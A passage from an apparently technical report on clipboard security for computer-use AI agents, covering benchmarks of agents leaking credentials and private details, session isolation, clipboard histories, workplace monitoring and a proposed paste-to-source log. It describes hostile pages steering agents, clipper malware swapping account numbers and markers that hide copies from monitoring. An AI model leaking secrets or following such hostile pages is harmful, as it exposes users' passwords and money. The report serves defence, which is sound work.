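The first sign of trouble is then the bank's message rejecting the sign-in. By that time the agent has sent the bank whatever was on the clipboard, possibly the password for another site. Repeated attempts could also lock the account.

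Many sign-in pages have a button that reveals the password. An agent that clicks it to check what it entered puts the password in the next screenshot, which the harness sends to the model. It would be safer for the harness to read the field through the browser and compare it with the stored password.

An agent can also paste the correct password into a password field on the wrong site. *CredLeakBench* (2026), which tests whether agents give away credentials, finds that agents rarely check the destination unless prompted, and that they treat a link from the user or an email as authorised. In one setting, GPT-5-mini's leakage fell from 71.9 to 22.4 per cent when the prompt gave the official domain and told the agent to compare the destination with it.

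Agents that do check tend to look only at the site's name. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 9.4 per cent of cases with a misspelled domain or a browser security warning, but in 90.6 per cent of cases with the right name and an unencrypted connection. Anyone who intercepted such a connection could read the password. The tests didn't measure pasting separately, but the same failure would send a pasted password to the wrong recipient.

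### Agents that send more than the task allows

An agent can make every click correctly and still disclose private information because it misjudges what the recipient should see. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a benchmark that measures this problem. It tests disclosure in general rather than clipboard use, but an agent relies on the same judgement when it chooses what to copy into a message.

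The benchmark uses a simulated workspace with six applications, including a calendar, a to-do list and a messenger. Each of its 117 scenarios gives the agent an ordinary request, such as sending a colleague a status update, and specifies which items the answer must include and which it must leave out. In the main test, the agent receives the contents of the applications as text and writes one message, calendar event or note. The output counts as a leak if it contains any forbidden item.

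The 15 agents leaked in 67.9 per cent of scenarios on average. The June 2026 abstract of *Capable but Careless* reported that 11 of the 15 leaked in more than half the scenarios. The current version puts the number at 12, which matches its table of results. These are five of the agents, with figures in per cent:

| Model | Included every required item | Leaked | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
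| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 41.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6 | 62.4 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 98.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.4 leaked information in 32.4 per cent of the scenarios it attempted, against 14.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. When refusals are included, it looks almost as careful as Opus, partly because it refused so often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at completing tasks and the worst at withholding information, so an office that chose an agent by success rate alone could easily pick one that leaks often.

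The average is a poor guide to how often agents leak in real offices, because Goel and Gurevych used an automated search that favoured scenarios in which trial agents completed the task and also leaked. This makes the test harder than ordinary work. They recommend using the rates to compare agents, not to estimate risk.

They also ran two agents in the live interface, where the agents had to click through the applications. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it attempted the disclosure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. Many other runs ended before the agent produced anything, so these samples are small.

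In one live run, the user asked Opus to check the to-do list and send a colleague named Nora a message "with the remaining" items. Opus sent her all 12, including reminders about a vet and a dry-cleaner. The benchmark counts this as a serious leak, though a person could read the request as asking for the whole list. The benchmark therefore partly measures how agents interpret vague instructions.

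Agents may leak passwords less often than reminders. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a later benchmark, finds that agents protect credit card numbers and similar identifiers much more reliably than contextual details, such as what a person likes. It also shows GPT-6 Astra disclosing inappropriate information in an update to a job candidate, so newer models haven't eliminated the problem.

In AgentCIBench, leakage in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent when the prompt required three of the models to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. The share of answers with every required item rose from 63.2 to 86.3 per cent. A separate model that removed sensitive items from finished drafts also reduced leaks, but it deleted so much that only 22.5 per cent of answers remained complete.

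### Clearing the clipboard and limiting who reads it

Clearing the clipboard after use prevents old data from being pasted by mistake or read later. According to Android Developers, Android does this automatically from version 13. The site also provides code for older versions that clears the clipboard after five seconds.

A fixed delay suits people better than agents. An agent may take longer than five seconds to switch windows and paste, which would leave the password field empty. The sample code also clears the clipboard when the time runs out even if something newer has replaced the password. A harness can avoid both problems by clearing the clipboard just after it confirms the paste, and only if the change counter hasn't moved since the copy. Clearing the clipboard doesn't remove the password from any program or device that has already received it.

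Since version 12, Android has also shown a brief message when an app reads data from the clipboard. A person holding the phone may notice it, but an agent may miss it if the message disappears before the next screenshot. In either case, the app already has the data by the time the message appears.

Permissions can block a clipboard read before it happens, but only if the system can tell wanted reads from unwanted ones. Android stops background apps from reading the clipboard, and Wayland normally offers it only to the application with keyboard focus. Neither protects a password if the agent opens a hostile app while the password is still on the clipboard.

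Remote desktops need a further setting, because remote desktop software often shares the clipboard between the two machines. Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365, which run Windows in the cloud, offer a one-way clipboard (Microsoft, 2024). If the agent works on the cloud machine, allowing copying only from the user to the agent keeps the agent's clipboard from reaching the user, but a password the user copies for something else may reach the agent's machine. Allowing copying only from the agent to the user prevents that, but a malicious page the agent visits could still put a link on the user's clipboard. An agent that receives its invoices as files probably doesn't need a shared clipboard.

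### Filling in a password without copying it

People can already avoid the clipboard by letting a password manager fill in the sign-in form. All participants in *How Blind and Low-Vision Users Manage Their Passwords* (2025) used password managers, and most used them this way, while a few copied and pasted.

A harness can do the same for an agent. The model returns an action such as `fill_password("bank")`, which names the secret without containing it. The harness looks up the password, checks that the browser has an encrypted connection to the bank's domain, and puts the password directly into the field. The password never enters the clipboard or the model's context, and ordinary code does the connection check that the agents in *CredLeakBench* tended to skip.

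If the harness delivers text by pasting, as some `type` actions may, the password still goes through the clipboard. If it sends key presses to whatever has focus, the password can end up in a search box. Once the password is in the page, scripts there can read it, so this method can't protect against a bank site that an attacker has altered.

Removing the reusable secret would go further. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes tying an agent's credentials to hardware, in the manner of passkeys, which let a device prove its identity without revealing the key it holds. The paper says a recurring cause of security incidents is credentials that work from anywhere and that the agent and neighbouring programs can read. Such credentials remain common. In an analysis the paper cites, 53 per cent of 5,205 open-source servers that connect models to tools relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens.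 Somebody has to put those keys and tokens in place, often by copying them.

### Giving the agent its own session

Session isolation means running the agent in its own login session, with a desktop and clipboard separate from the user's. The agent can't paste a password that the user copies in their own session. The harness can also clear the agent's clipboard without erasing anything the user has copied.

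Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2 June 2026) describes this as part of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a system for restricting what agents can do on Windows. The separate session covers the desktop, clipboard and input devices. It runs under its own user account, so Windows can attribute the activity to the agent. MXC also offers process isolation, a lighter option that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach but keeps the program in the user's environment.

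The first release was to support only non-interactive sessions. These usually have no screen or keyboard for a person to use, so it was unclear how much the release would help an agent that clicks through a payment form. On its project page from the same month, Microsoft listed session isolation as experimental, required a test version of Windows for it, and warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently".

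Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an earlier preview that gave agents a desktop in a separate session, called the agent workspace, where an agent uses applications while the user carries on working. The agent could still obtain access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads. With that access, it could read a password saved in a text file there without using the clipboard.

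Microsoft has since released MXC for general use, as *Microsoft Execution Containers* announced on 7 October 2026. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that session containers have their own desktop and clipboard and let agents interact with applications. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes them as the option for agents that need a graphical interface, so the limit to non-interactive sessions seems to have been lifted. Neither article explicitly says that session containers are no longer experimental, but both use that label only for another option, small virtual machines.

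Company-wide control is less complete. In *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, Millward (2026) reports that administrators will "soon" be able to manage MXC through Intune, Microsoft's tool for administering office computers, but mentions this only for process containers.

Not every agent on Windows gets a separate session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement for coding assistants in which the agent runs in the user's session, and containers may restrict only its tool calls and the code it executes. Anyone relying on a separate clipboard should check which arrangement their agent uses.

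### Leaks inside the agent's own session

A separate session protects the user's clipboard from the agent, but all the applications in the agent's session still share a clipboard. If the agent copies the bank password, a hostile extension in that session may be able to read it. The agent can also paste the password into a message to the supplier, because Windows treats this as an ordinary transfer between two permitted programs.

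The message to Nora shows the same limit, although no clipboard was involved. The to-do list and the messenger were in one workspace, and the agent had legitimate access to both, so moving that workspace into its own Windows session would not have stopped the message.

Putting each application in its own session would block such leaks, but it would also stop the agent from copying the account number from the PDF viewer to the browser. An office can instead limit what the session contains. An agent that pays invoices needs a PDF viewer, a browser and the folder of invoices. If the session has no messenger and no personal files, the agent has less to disclose and fewer places to send it, though it could still type a secret into the payment form's message to the supplier.

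## What clipboard histories and workplace monitoring record

An office that wants to check an agent's payment may already have a record of what the agent copied. Windows, macOS and KDE Plasma, a widely used Linux desktop, can each keep a clipboard history, a stored list of recently copied items that people can paste again. Many companies also run monitoring software to catch confidential data leaving their computers. Neither purpose requires a record linking a pasted value to its source, and such records are rare.

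### The built-in histories

Windows keeps no clipboard history until the user turns it on. The history then holds 25 entries of up to 4 MB each, according to Microsoft's *Using the clipboard*. A restart deletes everything the user hasn't pinned. An older article, Ctrl.blog's *Your clipboard is only as secure as your device*, also gives a twelve-hour limit, which Microsoft's page doesn't mention.

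On a Mac, the history is part of Spotlight, the system's search window. Apple added it in macOS 26. Apple's *Search your Clipboard history in Spotlight on Mac* explains that Spotlight may ask the user to enable the history and warns that sensitive information may appear there. Apple's pages give little detail about what the history keeps, so most details below come from a hands-on test, MacMost's *How To Use the Spotlight Clipboard History In macOS Tahoe*. MacRumors' *Apple Expands Spotlight Clipboard Settings in macOS Tahoe 26.1* (2025) reports a choice of time limits, which Apple added after that test.

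In KDE Plasma, a program called Klipper manages the clipboard history. KDE's *Configuring Klipper* describes the settings, and a configuration file that KDE publishes gives the defaults.

| | Windows | macOS 26 | KDE Plasma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | Text, HTML and bitmap images | Plain text, images, some links, and files | Text, and images if the user allows them; copied image files as file names |
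| Number of items | 25 | No apparent limit | 20, adjustable from 1 to 2,048 |
| How long | Until a restart, except for pinned items | 30 minutes, 8 hours or 7 days | Across log-ins, unless the user turns this off |
| Sync to other devices | Optional, through a Microsoft or work account | Reports conflict | Through a separate program, KDE Connect |
| Time of the copy | Available to programs | Shown with each item | Not mentioned in the settings |
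| Source application | Not shown | Not shown | Not known |

Sources disagree about whether the Mac's clipboard history includes items copied on other devices through Universal Clipboard. MacMost copied items on an iPhone and didn't find them in the Mac's history, but MacRumors' *Do More With Spotlight in macOS Tahoe* says the history syncs across devices. MacMost tested this directly, but on an earlier version than the one MacRumors describes.

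GNOME, the other large Linux desktop, has relied on add-ons for clipboard history. An older request on GNOME Discourse, *Copy/Paste Clipboard Manager (pls add built-in app)*, complained that these break with each new release. Add-ons can hold far more items than the built-in lists. In *RFE*, Wise (2025) gave a maximum of 65,535 items for GPaste and 100,000 for CopyQ, and asked KDE to remove Klipper's limit. A KDE developer declined because a nearly unlimited history would expose too many bugs.

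These limits matter to an office that hopes to review payments later. If the agent copies an account number, an amount and a reference for each invoice, the Windows history covers the last eight payments. Klipper covers the last six by default and 682 at its maximum, about seven months of work for an agent that makes 1,200 payments a year.

### A list of copies, not pastes

When the agent copies 2041 7733 from the PDF viewer, the clipboard history gains an entry with those digits. A reviewer can then read what was on the clipboard, which the screenshots don't show, and compare it with the invoice. But the entry doesn't show whether the agent then pasted the number once into the payment form, three times into different fields, into a message to somebody else, or not at all.

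A clipboard history can also undercount copies. MacMost found that copying the same text again on a Mac moves it to the top of the list and removes the older entry. If an agent copies a supplier's account number to make a payment on Monday and again on Thursday, the history shows only Thursday's copy.

The Mac's list also omits some copies, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a copy failed. MacMost reports that the list doesn't store text longer than about 16,000 characters, and that text copied from Apple's Mail program didn't appear, probably because of a bug. The history also doesn't preserve the formats the agent might have pasted. If a web page put one account number in the HTML and another in the plain text, a Mac user looking at the history would see only the plain-text number.

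None of the three lists names the invoice. A user asked for a way to stop KDE Connect from sharing copies made in chosen applications, and a developer replied in a bug report (KDE, 2022) that the program has no information about which application a copy came from.

Some third-party clipboard histories on the Mac display a source application, but they may have to infer it. *Identifying and Handling Transient or Special Data on the Clipboard*, a convention that Mac developers maintain among themselves, explains that a history program checks the change counter frequently and, when the counter rises, is likely to attribute the copy to the application in front. The convention lets a program correct this by adding a marker, `org.nspasteboard.source`, that names the real source.

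An attacker has no reason to make a clipper add that marker. If the clipper replaces the supplier's number while the PDF viewer is still in the foreground, the history may list the attacker's number, 6612 9056, as a copy from the PDF viewer. A harness that fills the clipboard with a function such as `copy_text` could accidentally cause a similar error. Even a correct entry identifies only the application the number was copied from, not the invoice.

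A history is also weak evidence because Windows and macOS both let the user delete a single item or the whole list. An agent that controls the mouse can do the same.

### Markers that keep an item out

A program can ask histories to skip what it copies by adding a marker to the clipboard alongside the data. Password managers are the main users. Microsoft's *Clipboard Formats* describes three markers for Windows:

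- `ExcludeClipboardContentFromMonitorProcessing` keeps the item out of the history and off the user's other devices, whatever value the program gives it.
- `CanIncludeInClipboardHistory`, with a value of zero, keeps the item out of the history but doesn't stop it from syncing.
- `CanUploadToCloudClipboard`, with a value of zero, stops the item from syncing but leaves it in the local history.

A password manager that used only the middle one could therefore keep a password out of the clipboard history on the agent's computer but still send it to another computer.

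Mac developers have a convention for marking clipboard data. `ConcealedType` marks confidential data, which a history program should hide on screen and either not write to a file or consider encrypting. `TransientType` marks data that will be on the clipboard only briefly, and `AutoGeneratedType` marks data that the user didn't choose to copy. By default, Maccy, a popular history program, doesn't record data with any of these markers.

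Klipper recognises a marker called `x-kde-passwordManagerHint` with the value `secret`. According to *Suggestion*, a request to the Linux desktop project Xfce, Klipper has honoured the marker by default since 2018, while CopyQ does so only if the user sets it up.

The system works only if both the program that copies and the program that records cooperate. Ctrl.blog tested 22 history programs and password managers for the Mac and found that all of them supported the convention. But it also reports that programs often apply a marker for one method of copying, such as the keyboard shortcut or the right-click menu, and not for another. Whether copied data is marked can therefore depend on whether the agent presses Ctrl+C or clicks the password manager's "Copy" button.

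Browser extensions are another gap. In December 2024, a 1Password employee confirmed on the password manager's support forum, 1Password Community, that its extension lacked the desktop program's protected copying. Users were still asking about it in early 2026. A Bitwarden user made a similar request for that password manager in the Bitwarden Community thread *(Linux) Prevent passwords from being stored in clipboard manager history*.

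The markers can also hide ordinary transfers from a reviewer. Windows Latest (2025) reports that Chromium uses the Windows markers for text copied in an Incognito window, so an agent browsing in that mode would leave no copies in the history. Enpass, a password manager, wrongly marks everything it copies as transient, according to the Mac convention's list of applications. The transient marker is meant for software that pastes text and then restores the old clipboard, so a harness whose `type` action works this way should use it too. Maccy would then omit an account number that the agent entered.

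Malware can set these markers as easily as a password manager can. If a clipper on Windows used one to exclude its replacement from the history, the history would still show the supplier's number as the latest copy, but Ctrl+V would paste the attacker's.

### What workplace monitoring adds

Data-loss monitoring software records some details that a clipboard history lacks, including file names and destinations. Microsoft's Purview works through the operating system, and Google's Chrome Enterprise Premium works inside the browser. In both, an administrator writes rules for which events the software records, blocks or ignores.

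Purview can record when someone copies from a protected file, uploads a file to a website or pastes text into a supported browser. File events include the file's name and location, the application and the user's account, and upload events also include the destination. If the agent drags `invoice.pdf` into the payment form and a suitable rule is in place, Purview records the file's full path, which doesn't appear in the screenshots or on the page.

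Copying and pasting is harder to reconstruct because the copy and the paste are separate events. When someone pastes text into a browser, Purview evaluates the text itself, regardless of how the company classified the source file. A reviewer might find a copy from `invoice.pdf` at 10:14 and a paste into the bank's website at 10:15. The two events probably belong together, but clipper malware could have replaced the copied text in between.

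Chrome's clipboard rules can specify both a source and a destination if both are websites. If the supplier published its account number on a web page, the company could have Chrome report any paste from that page into the bank's form. But when the number comes from a desktop PDF viewer, Chrome can detect only that the text came from outside the browser.

The payment might not produce a paste event. Rules for bank details usually match a number of the right length only when it is near a phrase such as "account number", because eight digits could be almost anything, and the agent pastes only the digits. Chrome's content scan also skips pasted text of less than 100 bytes by default, and "2041 7733" has nine characters. An office that pays its suppliers online may also have exempted the bank's website, because sending account numbers there is normal business.

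Monitoring software generally identifies the account and the device, not who is using the mouse. If an agent works in an employee's session, its pastes appear under that employee's name. Windows can give an agent its own account in a separate session, which makes its actions easier to distinguish. But if an employee takes over that session to finish a payment, the log records the employee's clicks as the agent's.

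Ctrl.blog notes that desktop systems keep no log of which applications have accessed the clipboard. If a hostile extension reads a bank password from the clipboard, that access therefore won't appear in a clipboard history, and a rule about pastes into websites won't detect it.

### Five transfers in three records

The table shows what a reviewer could expect from each record in the invoice example, assuming the clipboard history is on and the company has rules that cover these events but don't store the pasted text itself.

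| Transfer | Clipboard history | Monitoring in the operating system | Monitoring in the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paste of 2041 7733 | The number | A copy from the invoice and a paste into the bank's site | A paste from outside the browser |
| Stale paste of 5830 2019 | The old number, but no entry for the invoice's | A paste, but no new copy from the invoice | The same as a normal paste |
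| Clipper replaces the number with 6612 9056 | Usually both numbers, close together | The same as a normal paste | The same as a normal paste |
| Password pasted into a masked field | Nothing if the password manager marked it, otherwise the readable password | A paste at most, without a file as its source | A paste at most |
| Invoice dragged to the upload area | Nothing | The file's name and path, and the site | The file's name and the site |

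The clipboard history is the most useful of these records for showing that an account number was replaced, because the agent is unlikely to have copied two different numbers within a second. The history doesn't always contain both numbers, however. Clipper malware that Windows notifies of every clipboard change may replace the number before the history program reads it. If a web page altered the copied text, the supplier's number never reached the clipboard, so the history contains only the attacker's.

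A stale paste is harder to recognise because the evidence is a missing history entry, which can have other causes. The agent may have typed the number instead of copying it, or a marker may have kept the copy out of the history. The reviewer has to find a Ctrl+C at the right moment in the trace and then check whether the history gained an entry. If it didn't, and the field contains last month's number, the copy probably failed.

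Dragging an invoice leaves no entry in the clipboard history, but copying it in the file manager would leave one on a Mac. Apple's *Find what you need with Spotlight on Mac* lists files among the items the history can find. Microsoft's list of supported formats for Windows clipboard history doesn't include files.

### Secrets that would otherwise vanish

Switching on a clipboard history in the agent's session leaves copied passwords exposed for longer. Instead of disappearing when the agent copies something else, an unmarked password stays in the list through the next 24 copies on Windows, or for up to seven days on a Mac.

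1Password automatically removes copied passwords from the clipboard, but a clipboard history may already have saved them. This problem led to Klipper's marker. KDE's proposal for the marker, *Klipper*, describes password managers that cleared the clipboard after about ten seconds while the password remained in Klipper's list.

One of Klipper's default settings also prevents the clipboard from becoming empty. If a harness clears the clipboard before each copy to prevent stale pastes, Klipper may undo the clearing.

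Klipper also saves its history to disk between sessions by default, so anyone who copies the agent's machine to use as a template may copy old passwords with it. *KDE Plasma built-in Klipper saves clipboard history to Disk* (reports_go_brrr, 2025) reports that even with saving turned off, version 6.3.2 still wrote copied text to files that the user's other programs could read. A KDE contributor reproduced the fault, and another pointed out that Klipper deletes the files when it exits and when it starts. Someone proposed a possible fix within two days, so newer versions may behave differently.

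An agent makes this worse because it can open the clipboard history. On Windows, pressing Windows+V displays recently copied items. The harness's next screenshot then sends any password in the list to the model and into the trace, even if the agent opened the list only to retrieve an invoice reference copied a few minutes earlier. A hostile web page could also instruct the agent to open the list. On Linux, the history may reach the model without a screenshot. One contributor to the discussion of the Klipper fault noted that programs can read the history through the desktop's accessibility interface, which is also where a harness gets its text description of the screen.

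Sync can carry the same items out of the agent's session. It can also bring items in. If the agent works on a cloud computer signed in to the employee's work account, and both machines sync their clipboard histories, a password the employee copies at home can appear in the agent's history, so having separate clipboards offers little protection.

An office that doesn't need a clipboard history in the agent's session can turn it off, but should check that it stays off, which the harness can do at the start of each session. A single user on the Apple Developer Forums reports that on macOS 26 the clipboard feature came back on after a restart. If the office keeps the history for reviewing payments, the harness should enter passwords without using the clipboard, or add the exclusion marker whenever it has to copy one.

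## How a transfer log could link each paste to its source

Researchers in robotic process automation (RPA) already log copies and pastes together with the cell or field involved. In RPA, a script repeats clerical work by operating the same programs as a person, and researchers record employees at work to find out what the script should do. A transfer log for agents could build on these recordings, though they are meant to find repetitive work rather than wrong values.

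### How office automation research records copying

Leno, Dumas and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Discovery of Data Transformations for Robotic Process Automation*, use a task modelled on student admissions at the University of Melbourne. An employee copies a student's details from an Excel spreadsheet into a web form, one cell at a time. Four rows of their log cover a single date:

| Time | Action | Where | Content | Cell or field | Value of cell or field |
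|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:02:50 | Copy cell | Worksheet | 11/04/1986 | C3 | 11/04/1986 |
| 19:02:52 | Click field | Web | | Date | Empty |
| 19:02:53 | Paste | Web | 11/04/1986 | Date | Empty |
| 19:02:58 | Edit field | Web | | Date | 11-04-1986 |

The paste and the edit have separate rows, so a reader can distinguish the pasted text from the text the employee left in the field. In this example, the employee changed the slashes to hyphens after pasting.

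A tool called Action Logger made the recording. In *Action Logger*, Leno, Polyvyanyy and colleagues describe its three parts, which all write to one log file: a plug-in for Excel, a plug-in for Chrome and a monitor for the system clipboard. The plug-ins get their information from the applications, so the log contains the cell name "C3" instead of a click at screen coordinates, which would change with the size of the window. The tool records this much detail only in Excel and Chrome. If an employee copied an account number from a PDF viewer, the clipboard monitor might record the text but not the invoice or page it came from.

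*SmartRPA* (Agostinelli, Lupia and colleagues, 2021) combines recorders in a similar way. It has one each for the operating system, Microsoft Office and web browsers, and a checkbox for the clipboard.

Each of these tools has its own log format. *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs* (Abb and Rehse, 2022) compares 12 research approaches and nine commercial tools, and presents a common format. An event in this model consists of an action and the object it acts on, such as a text field, along with the time and any input. The model also records the field's current state, which Abb and Rehse consider necessary for tracking the effects of copying and pasting. The user need not be a person, so the model could also describe an agent's actions. But none of its nine components connects one event to another, so software has to work out afterwards which copy supplied a paste.

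### How matched copies and pastes reveal a routine

The 2020 paper links each paste to its source with a short procedure. For each field in the form, the software takes the value after the last edit, finds every paste into that field, and pairs each paste with the most recent copy before it. The result is an example of a transfer, which records the source cells, their values, and the final value they produced. The name field, for instance, received two pastes, "Albert" from cell A3 and "Rauf" from B3, and ended up as "Albert Rauf".

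A second program uses such examples to work out the rule that turns the input into the output, such as joining two names with a space. Leno and colleagues recorded 50 runs of the student task, which involved nine transformations. When the software searched for one rule to cover the whole form, it ran out of time without finding any of them. When it searched field by field, it found five in almost three hours. When the researchers also grouped the values by pattern, such as digits separated by slashes, it found all nine in 131 seconds.

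*Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study that tested a fuller version on 13 logs. Nine were artificial, two came from simulated office tasks, and two came from university employees processing scholarship applications in their usual way. The software found five routines in the first employee's log, which the employee confirmed were correct. It found no correct routine in the second log because that employee kept switching between several worksheets, and the software couldn't identify where one task ended and the next began. This would be easier for a harness, which has the start and end times of each agent session.

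None of these tests measured how often the software paired a paste with the right copy. The pairing also depends on assumptions that are reasonable for finding routines but unsafe for reviewing payments.

- The 2020 procedure pairs a paste with the latest copy without comparing their contents. If a clipper replaced 2041 7733 with 6612 9056, the software would treat the change as one more transformation to explain.
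- Both papers assume that the final values are correct.
- The 2021 software deletes any copy that has no paste before the next copy. For a reviewer, that copy may be the only sign that the agent first selected the wrong number.

Later work also tries to filter out mistakes. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli, 2025) counts copying and pasting the wrong spreadsheet cells as noise. Its method sorts tasks by how often each action occurs and ignores the values, so a payment to the wrong account would look the same as a correct one. An agent's log has to keep the unusual transfers that these methods are designed to filter out.

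### What an entry for an agent could contain

The entry below is a proposed design, shown for a normal paste of the account number. It takes the source, destination and field values from the RPA logs and adds clipboard details that those logs don't contain.

| Part of the entry | Example | In the RPA logs above? |
|---|---|---|
| Session and step | Session 118, copy at step 3, paste at step 6 | Times, and sometimes a task label |
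| Actor | Agent | Yes, in some |
| Source | PDF viewer, `invoice.pdf`, page 1, highlighted text 2041 7733 | Yes, for cells and web fields |
| Formats and size | Plain text, 9 characters; styled text, 412 characters | No |
| Fingerprint of the contents | One for each format | No |
| Clipboard change counter | 310 before the copy, 312 after it, 312 before the paste | No |
| Destination | Browser, the bank's address, field "Account number" | Yes |
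| Field value | Empty before the paste, 2041 7733 after it | Yes |
| Screenshots | Frames 2 and 6 | Many commercial tools keep them outside the log |

The actor matters if the agent shares a desktop with the user. The user can overwrite the account number on the clipboard by copying something else, and the log entry should then link the paste to the user's copy. If neither the agent nor the user changed the clipboard, the actor is a background program or unknown.

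A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the contents. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. The harness can therefore show that the clipboard held the same text at two moments without storing the text itself. This is useful because secrets easily end up in a log of values. In Abb and Rehse's worked example, one row contains a readable user name and password.

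However, an ordinary fingerprint protects an account number poorly. There are only 100 million eight-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates ten million fingerprints a second could try them all in ten seconds and find the one that matches the log. The harness should mix a secret key into the calculation so that nobody without the key can do this.

Each format needs its own fingerprint, because the HTML and the plain text of a single copy can contain different numbers.

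### Matching a paste to its copy

This procedure is also a proposal. It has five steps:

1. **Record the copy.** Before sending Ctrl+C, the harness reads the change counter and, if the program makes it available, the highlighted text. After the copy, it waits for the counter to rise and records the formats and fingerprints. If the counter doesn't rise within a set time, it marks the copy as failed.
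2. **Watch for changes.** Until the paste, the harness records every further rise in the counter, the new fingerprint and, on Windows, the window that owns the clipboard. It notes whether an action by the agent or the user explains the change.
3. **Record the paste.** Just before Ctrl+V, the harness reads the clipboard and the counter once more. It also records the window, the page address, the field that has focus and the field's current value.
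4. **Read the field back.** The harness does this after the paste and again after the focus moves on, because some forms reformat a value only when the user leaves the field.
5. **Classify the result.** The harness compares the readings and gives the transfer one of five labels.

The harness could also empty the clipboard before the copy, as an automation step in MuleSoft's *Read Clipboard* does.

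The harness applies the labels in this order:

- **Stale:** the latest copy failed, and the clipboard still holds the contents of an earlier one.
- **Replaced:** the clipboard contents before the paste differ from the highlighted text or from the contents just after the copy, and no recorded copy explains the difference.
- **Matched:** the contents stayed the same, and the field received them exactly.
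- **Transformed:** the contents stayed the same, and a rule approved for that field explains the new value.
- **Unknown:** the readings fit none of these, or one of them is missing.

Each field needs its own rules for transformed values. Removing the space from 2041 7733 is harmless, but removing the leading zeros from 00417733, as spreadsheets routinely do, is not. An office could derive the rules from past transfers, as the RPA software does, but somebody would need to check those transfers first, because the software would also derive rules from any errors in them.

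A transfer can be labeled "matched" even when the payment is wrong. If the agent highlights the customer number and pastes it into the account field, the transfer gets this label because the contents stay the same. The entry records the page and the highlighted text, so a reviewer can find the mistake without searching the whole trace.

### Four runs of the same transfer

Suppose the agent highlights 2041 7733 on the invoice in four separate runs. The table shows the text for readability, but the log could hold fingerprints instead. The three counter readings are taken before the copy, after the copy and before the paste.

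| Run | Counter | Clipboard after copy | Clipboard before paste | Field after paste | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310, 312, 312 | 2041 7733 | 2041 7733 | 2041 7733 | Matched |
| 2 | 402, 404, 404 | 2041 7733 | 2041 7733 | 20417733 | Transformed |
| 3 | 518, 518, 518 | 5830 2019 | 5830 2019 | 5830 2019 | Stale |
| 4 | 640, 642, 644 | 2041 7733 | 6612 9056 | 6612 9056 | Replaced |

In run 2, a script on the payment form removed the space. In run 3, the PDF viewer ignored Ctrl+C, so the counter didn't change and the agent pasted last month's supplier. In run 4, the copy worked, but the counter rose again before the paste, although nobody had copied anything else.

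A harness that compared only the clipboard before the paste with the field after it would pass runs 3 and 4, where the two values match but the money would go to the wrong account. It would also flag run 2, where the values differ but nothing is wrong.

If the clipper in run 4 had acted before the harness first read the clipboard, both readings would be 6612 9056, and the counter might have risen from 640 to 644 straight away. A rise of four proves little, because a program that offers more formats can also raise the counter further. To detect the swap, the harness would have to compare the clipboard with the highlighted text. The same comparison catches a web page that alters the text as it is copied. If the PDF viewer doesn't make its highlighted text available, the harness has no independent reading of the source and should label the transfer unknown, because labeling it matched would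 hide the attack.

Timestamps alone would not show the order of events in run 4, because the log in the 2020 paper records only whole seconds. A clipper that checks the clipboard every 200 milliseconds can replace a number within the same second it was copied. The counter shows the order of changes even when they have the same timestamp.

### The equivalent entry for a drop

A drag has no clipboard counter, and it stores nothing that could go stale. If the agent drags the invoice into the payment form's upload area, the entry could contain:

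- **Source:** Explorer, the full path of `invoice.pdf`, and a fingerprint of the file taken before the drag.
- **Gesture:** the start and end points, any key the agent held, and a screenshot from just before the release.
- **Contents:** the formats offered and the size of the file.
- **Destination:** the bank's address and the upload area under the pointer.
- **Result:** the file name the page displays, a fingerprint of the file the page received, and whether the original is still at its old path.

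The harness labels the drop as matched if the two fingerprints agree, so it can tell apart two suppliers' files that have the same name. To get the second fingerprint, the harness needs a browser extension that can read the file when the page receives it. For a drop into a shared folder, the harness can read the file at its new location instead.

Syteca's *Viewing Clipboard Text Data* lists drag-and-drop among the operations its monitoring software already captures text from, and treats it as equivalent to a cut or copy followed by a paste. That works for text, but a log entry for a dragged file should record whether the file was copied or moved.

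### Where to record the transfer

No single part of the computer has all the information for an entry. The table compares four places where software could collect it.

| Capture point | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The agent's actions, step numbers and screenshots, and the clipboard if it reads it | Copies by the user, and copies or pastes inside a script |
| Browser extension | The page, the field, the pasted text and the value afterwards | Everything in desktop programs |
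| Accessibility interface | Window titles, field names, highlighted text and field values, if a program provides them | Programs that provide little or nothing, and changes to the clipboard |
| Operating system | Changes to the clipboard by any program | The document a copy came from, and the field a paste went to |

The harness is the obvious place to log transfers because it carries out the agent's actions, but it has to log more than the actions themselves. When a person copies something, for example, WorkFusion's recorder for office automation captures the key combination or mouse clicks but doesn't automatically add a clipboard action. A harness that logs only `Ctrl+C` likewise records the keypress but not the clipboard operation it triggers.

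A dedicated clipboard function gives the harness more to record than a keyboard shortcut does. Microsoft's functions for office automation return the clipboard text as a variable and raise an error if they can't read or set it. An agent harness with similar functions could log a failure immediately, whereas a failed shortcut normally produces no error.

Recorders that watch for copy commands can miss those they don't recognise. Syteca's software recognises shortcuts, right-click commands and application menu commands that contain the words "Cut", "Copy" or "Paste", so it might miss a click on a toolbar button that shows only an icon. A recorder that watched the change counter would detect the copy however the agent made it, but the counter doesn't rise when a program pastes.

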